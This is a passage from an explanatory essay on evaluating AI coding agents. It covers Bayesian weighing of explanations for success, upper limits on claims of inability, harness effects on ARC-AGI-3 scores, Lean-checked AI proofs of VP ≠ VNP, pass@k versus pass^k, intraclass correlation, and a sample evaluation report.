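For understanding, the product is 0.40 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.245. The four products add up to 0.283, and dividing each by that sum gives the final weights. The weight on understanding rises to 0.53 after the first success, 0.66 after the second and 0.87 after the third.

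Some probabilities in the table allow for mixed cases. An agent with a memorized fix might still recognize the program under its new names, so that entry is 0.3 instead of zero. A clear rule in the documentation might override a weak search habit, but an agent that always rounded at the end would fail under the new law, as in the crossed design.

Each probability applies to a whole group of ten runs. An agent that understands the task is 8.5 times as likely to succeed under the new law as one that relies on memory. Applying that ratio once per run would raise it to about two billion, which would wrongly treat ten runs on one version of the task as ten separate checks.

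Suppose the first two checks succeed but the agent fails under the new law. The probabilities for the third check become 0.15, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, and the final weights are 0.28 for understanding, 0.26 for memory, 0.08 for habit and 0.38 for a shared-input error. Reporting "passed two of three checks" would mislead readers, because the failed check was the best at separating understanding from memory. But the failure doesn't prove that the agent lacks understanding. The evaluator should next repeat the test without the customer's request, because an error from that shared input is now the most likely explanation.

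### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the results of the checks are independent given any one explanation. That assumption fails if the checks share something, such as a set of tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests accept any patch at all. After three successes, the probability that the agent understands the task is then 79% instead of 87%, and the probability that the tests accept any patch rises from 5% to 16%. Using an accountant's hand-calculated totals for one of the checks would remove much of this doubt.

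The starting weights matter more for some explanations than for others. Together, the three successes favor understanding over memory by a factor of 41 and over habit by 11, but over a shared-input error by only 3.6. An evaluator who strongly suspected memory, and started with weights of 0.2 for understanding, 0.6 for memory and 0.1 for each of the others, would end with a weight of 0.80 on understanding. If the evaluator instead gave 0.6 to a shared-input error and 0.1 to memory, understanding would end at 0.53.

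The next check should therefore target the shared input. The evaluator could keep the original law but have the customer wrongly ask the agent to round every line. If the agent still rounds only the total, the probability that it understands the task rises from 0.53 to 0.86. This assumes that the result has a probability of 0.8 under understanding, 0.9 under memory, 0.8 under habit and 0.1 under a shared-input error.

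The final weight is not a success rate, since an agent that understands a task can still fail some runs. The example also covers only one invoicing program, so it supports a claim about that program under several changes. A claim about invoicing programs in general requires testing a sample of them.

### Claiming that an agent can't do something

One success on a sound test shows that an agent can do a task at least sometimes. Showing that it cannot do the task is harder, because the next run might succeed.

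If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this equals 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit after a hundred failures is about 3%. For small n, 3/n is too high. It gives 30% after ten failures and 60% after five, when the exact limits are about 26% and 45%. Claude's five failures on the Astropy bug are therefore compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

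Even this limit applies only to the starting point that the runs shared. Suppose the claim is about all reasonable ways of setting up the task, and success rates vary between them according to the beta distribution used earlier, with ρ = 0.5. Ten failures from one starting point are then compatible with an average success rate of up to about 75%. A thousand failures from that starting point would lower the limit only to 38%, compared with 0.3% if the runs were independent. Ten failures, one from each of ten randomly chosen starting points, would bring the limit back to 26%, so an evaluator who wants to claim that the agent can't do the task should spread the runs across starting points.

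Sometimes no run can succeed because the test environment is faulty. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, prepared 129 coding tasks for a small Gemma 4 agent and first checked the developers' own fixes, of which only 37 passed. Installing missing packages that the tests needed raised this to 68, and matching another package's version to each task raised it to 105. Before these repairs, an agent that wrote the developers' exact fix would have failed 92 of the 129 tasks, however many times it ran.

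More runs can't rule out the possibility that the environment is causing the failures. If there is initially a 50% chance that an agent can do a task, and a 10% chance that the environment makes every run fail, the probability that the agent can do the task never falls below 9%, even after a million failures. Running a known correct solution in the same environment can reduce this doubt more than all of those runs, because it tests whether success is possible there.

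### Failures caused by the harness: ARC-AGI-3

An environment may accept a correct solution and still prevent the agent from working properly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to find out the rules and the goal by acting. People have solved all of the games, but scores depend heavily on what the harness lets a model keep from one turn to the next.

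ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The gap was widest at the low reasoning-effort setting, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

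Reporting a score without its harness hides this gap. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-6.2, added in November 2026, at 100%, without naming a harness. Someone who saw only that table would not know that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first using the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's own harness retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation. OpenAI chose this game as an illustration, and the result doesn't show that other companies' models would have improved as much. But Sol's failures, at least, came from the harness. Because models from several companies had failed at the same game, the false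 conclusion that Sol couldn't solve it had looked well supported.

The lower scores are still accurate for a model that has to rely on its own notes, and ARC Prize keeps the standard harness partly because it allows fair comparisons between companies. But it would be a mistake to report the scores as limits of the model in every harness.

An evaluator who tries a better harness must also avoid one that does the agent's work for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. By this standard, the evaluator in the invoice case could give the agent a longer memory but not a hint about which tax rule matters.

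### When an outside check makes agreement unnecessary

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of the same theorem, VP ≠ VNP. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same products, but half of the determinant's terms have a minus sign. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n⁴. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent, and the two proofs established that he was right.

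The two companies' models reached the same result, and both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. One proof that passes establishes the theorem, however the model found it and however many other runs failed. The agreement between the models, which would normally be good evidence for the result, therefore adds almost nothing here.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written shortly before the two proofs appeared, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. The post also gives some idea of what Lean adds. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three were later retracted because of a sign error, and none of those had Lean code.

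Whether the two proofs agree also depends on the level at which they are compared. Both establish the same theorem, but they give different lower bounds on how hard the permanent is to compute. Anthropic's proof implies that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to a power proportional to (log n)^(4/3), while in OpenAI's proof the power is proportional to (log n)^(5/4). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, which is all that VP ≠ VNP requires.

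Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave a tentative first impression that the two proofs use similar methods. Both compress a calculation in a difficult way and finish with diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, adds that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases and needs diagonalization for only one. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and that the companies released them about four hours apart.

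The proofs may be similar because the models share search habits or trained on the same literature. The problem may also have allowed few approaches, since Aaronson points out that diagonalization should let the proofs avoid a known barrier that blocks many others. Whatever the cause, the similarity doesn't weaken the evidence for the theorem, because that evidence comes from the checker.

The source of agreement would matter much more for an unchecked proof. Scientific American describes two groups of researchers who submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Both groups credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. As evidence, their agreement is closer to two runs of one model than to independent confirmation, though someone who knew only the researchers' names might not realize this.

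Relatively few tasks have outside checks this strong. The proofs establish only that both companies' models can prove a theorem of this difficulty. Estimating how often they succeed would also require knowing about the failed attempts.

### Success at least once and success every time

A single success rate can hide differences between runs, as Renor's experiment shows. The same agent attempted 48 tasks twice with nothing changed between the runs. It solved a similar number each time, 25 and then 28, but the outcome changed on 9 tasks. It solved 22 tasks both times and 31 at least once.

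This noise is large enough to produce a false finding. Renor tested whether reminding the agent of its last finding helped. On the first 48 tasks, each run once with the reminder and once without, the reminder raised the success rate by 8.3 points. On another 50 tasks, the reminder lowered the rate by 10 points. Over all 98 tasks, the number of successes with and without the reminder differed by one.

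To separate what an agent can do from what it does dependably, evaluators can report pass@k, which needs only one success in k runs, next to pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Renor's agent had a pass@2 of 65% and a pass^2 of 46%. With more runs than k, an evaluator can estimate both from every possible group of k runs. If c of n runs succeed on a task,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

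and the evaluator averages each over the tasks. If six of ten runs succeed, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%.

The gap between pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds) and pass^5 (the chance that all five do) widens when success varies from run to run. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and never on the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both have a success rate of 50%, but pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50% for the first agent and 97% and 3% for the second. The second agent is far more useful if someone can check every patch and discard the bad ones, but the first is safer if patches go straight to customers, provided its owner knows which half of the tasks to give it.

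### Variation within and between tasks

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, puts this difference into one number. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, define it as

σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks' success rates and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task. The first agent above has an ICC of 1 and the second an ICC of 0. For runs scored as right or wrong, the ICC is the same quantity as the error correlation ρ, so an evaluator who reports it also gives readers what they need to calculate the effective number of runs. For Renor's agent it is about 0.62.

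Mustahsan and colleagues ran two agents with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools. On the hardest level, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with an ICC of 0.63. On the two easier levels, GPT-5's ICC was 0.75 to 0.77, which they classify as roughly the start of good reliability. This consistency also means that a second run reveals little that the first did not, so ten runs at an ICC of 0.77 are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

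Some of the failures on the hardest questions could also be due to the harness's time limit, because Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any run that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong.

They also recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it, which is too strict. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails the rest has an ICC of 1. If an update gives it an even chance on the tasks it used to fail, its success rate rises from 50% to 75% without getting worse on any task, but its ICC drops to 0.33. The ICC also depends on the mix of tasks, so it is hard to compare across benchmarks.

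ICC estimates from few runs tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, so Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 runs for complex tasks. But much of the drop seems to come from their formula, which treats the variance of the observed task averages as the variance between tasks. With T runs per task, those averages also contain random variation of about σ_w²/T. Subtracting this removes most of the bias and makes smaller experiments usable, though still imprecise.

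### A sample report

The table below shows what an evaluator might publish about the invoicing agent after testing it on 20 programs. The figures are again invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can repair rounding errors in unfamiliar invoicing programs when the documentation contains the tax law |
| Starting points | One model and harness, 20 private programs, five seeds each, no internet access, 60-minute limit |
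| Number of runs | 100, with none left out |
| Rule for sameness | Two patches agree if their programs give equal totals on 200 test invoices |
| Success rate | 68% |
| Success in at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 16 of 20 programs |
| Success in all five runs (pass^5) | 11 of 20 programs |
| Variation | Between programs 0.172, within programs 0.055, ICC 0.76 |
| Joint failures | 4 programs failed in all five runs, and on 3 of them all five patches gave the same wrong totals |
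| Environment check | A known correct patch passes on all 20 programs, and an empty patch fails on all 20 |
| Further checks | Results for renamed programs, locked files and changed laws, with the expected results written down beforehand |

These figures support the claim that the agent can often do the task, but not that it does so reliably. They also don't show that the four programs it never fixed are beyond its ability, since five failures on one program are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. The evaluator should first read the patches for the three programs with identical wrong totals to see whether something in the instructions led to them, then run the agent on the same programs with a reworded specification and a different harness.
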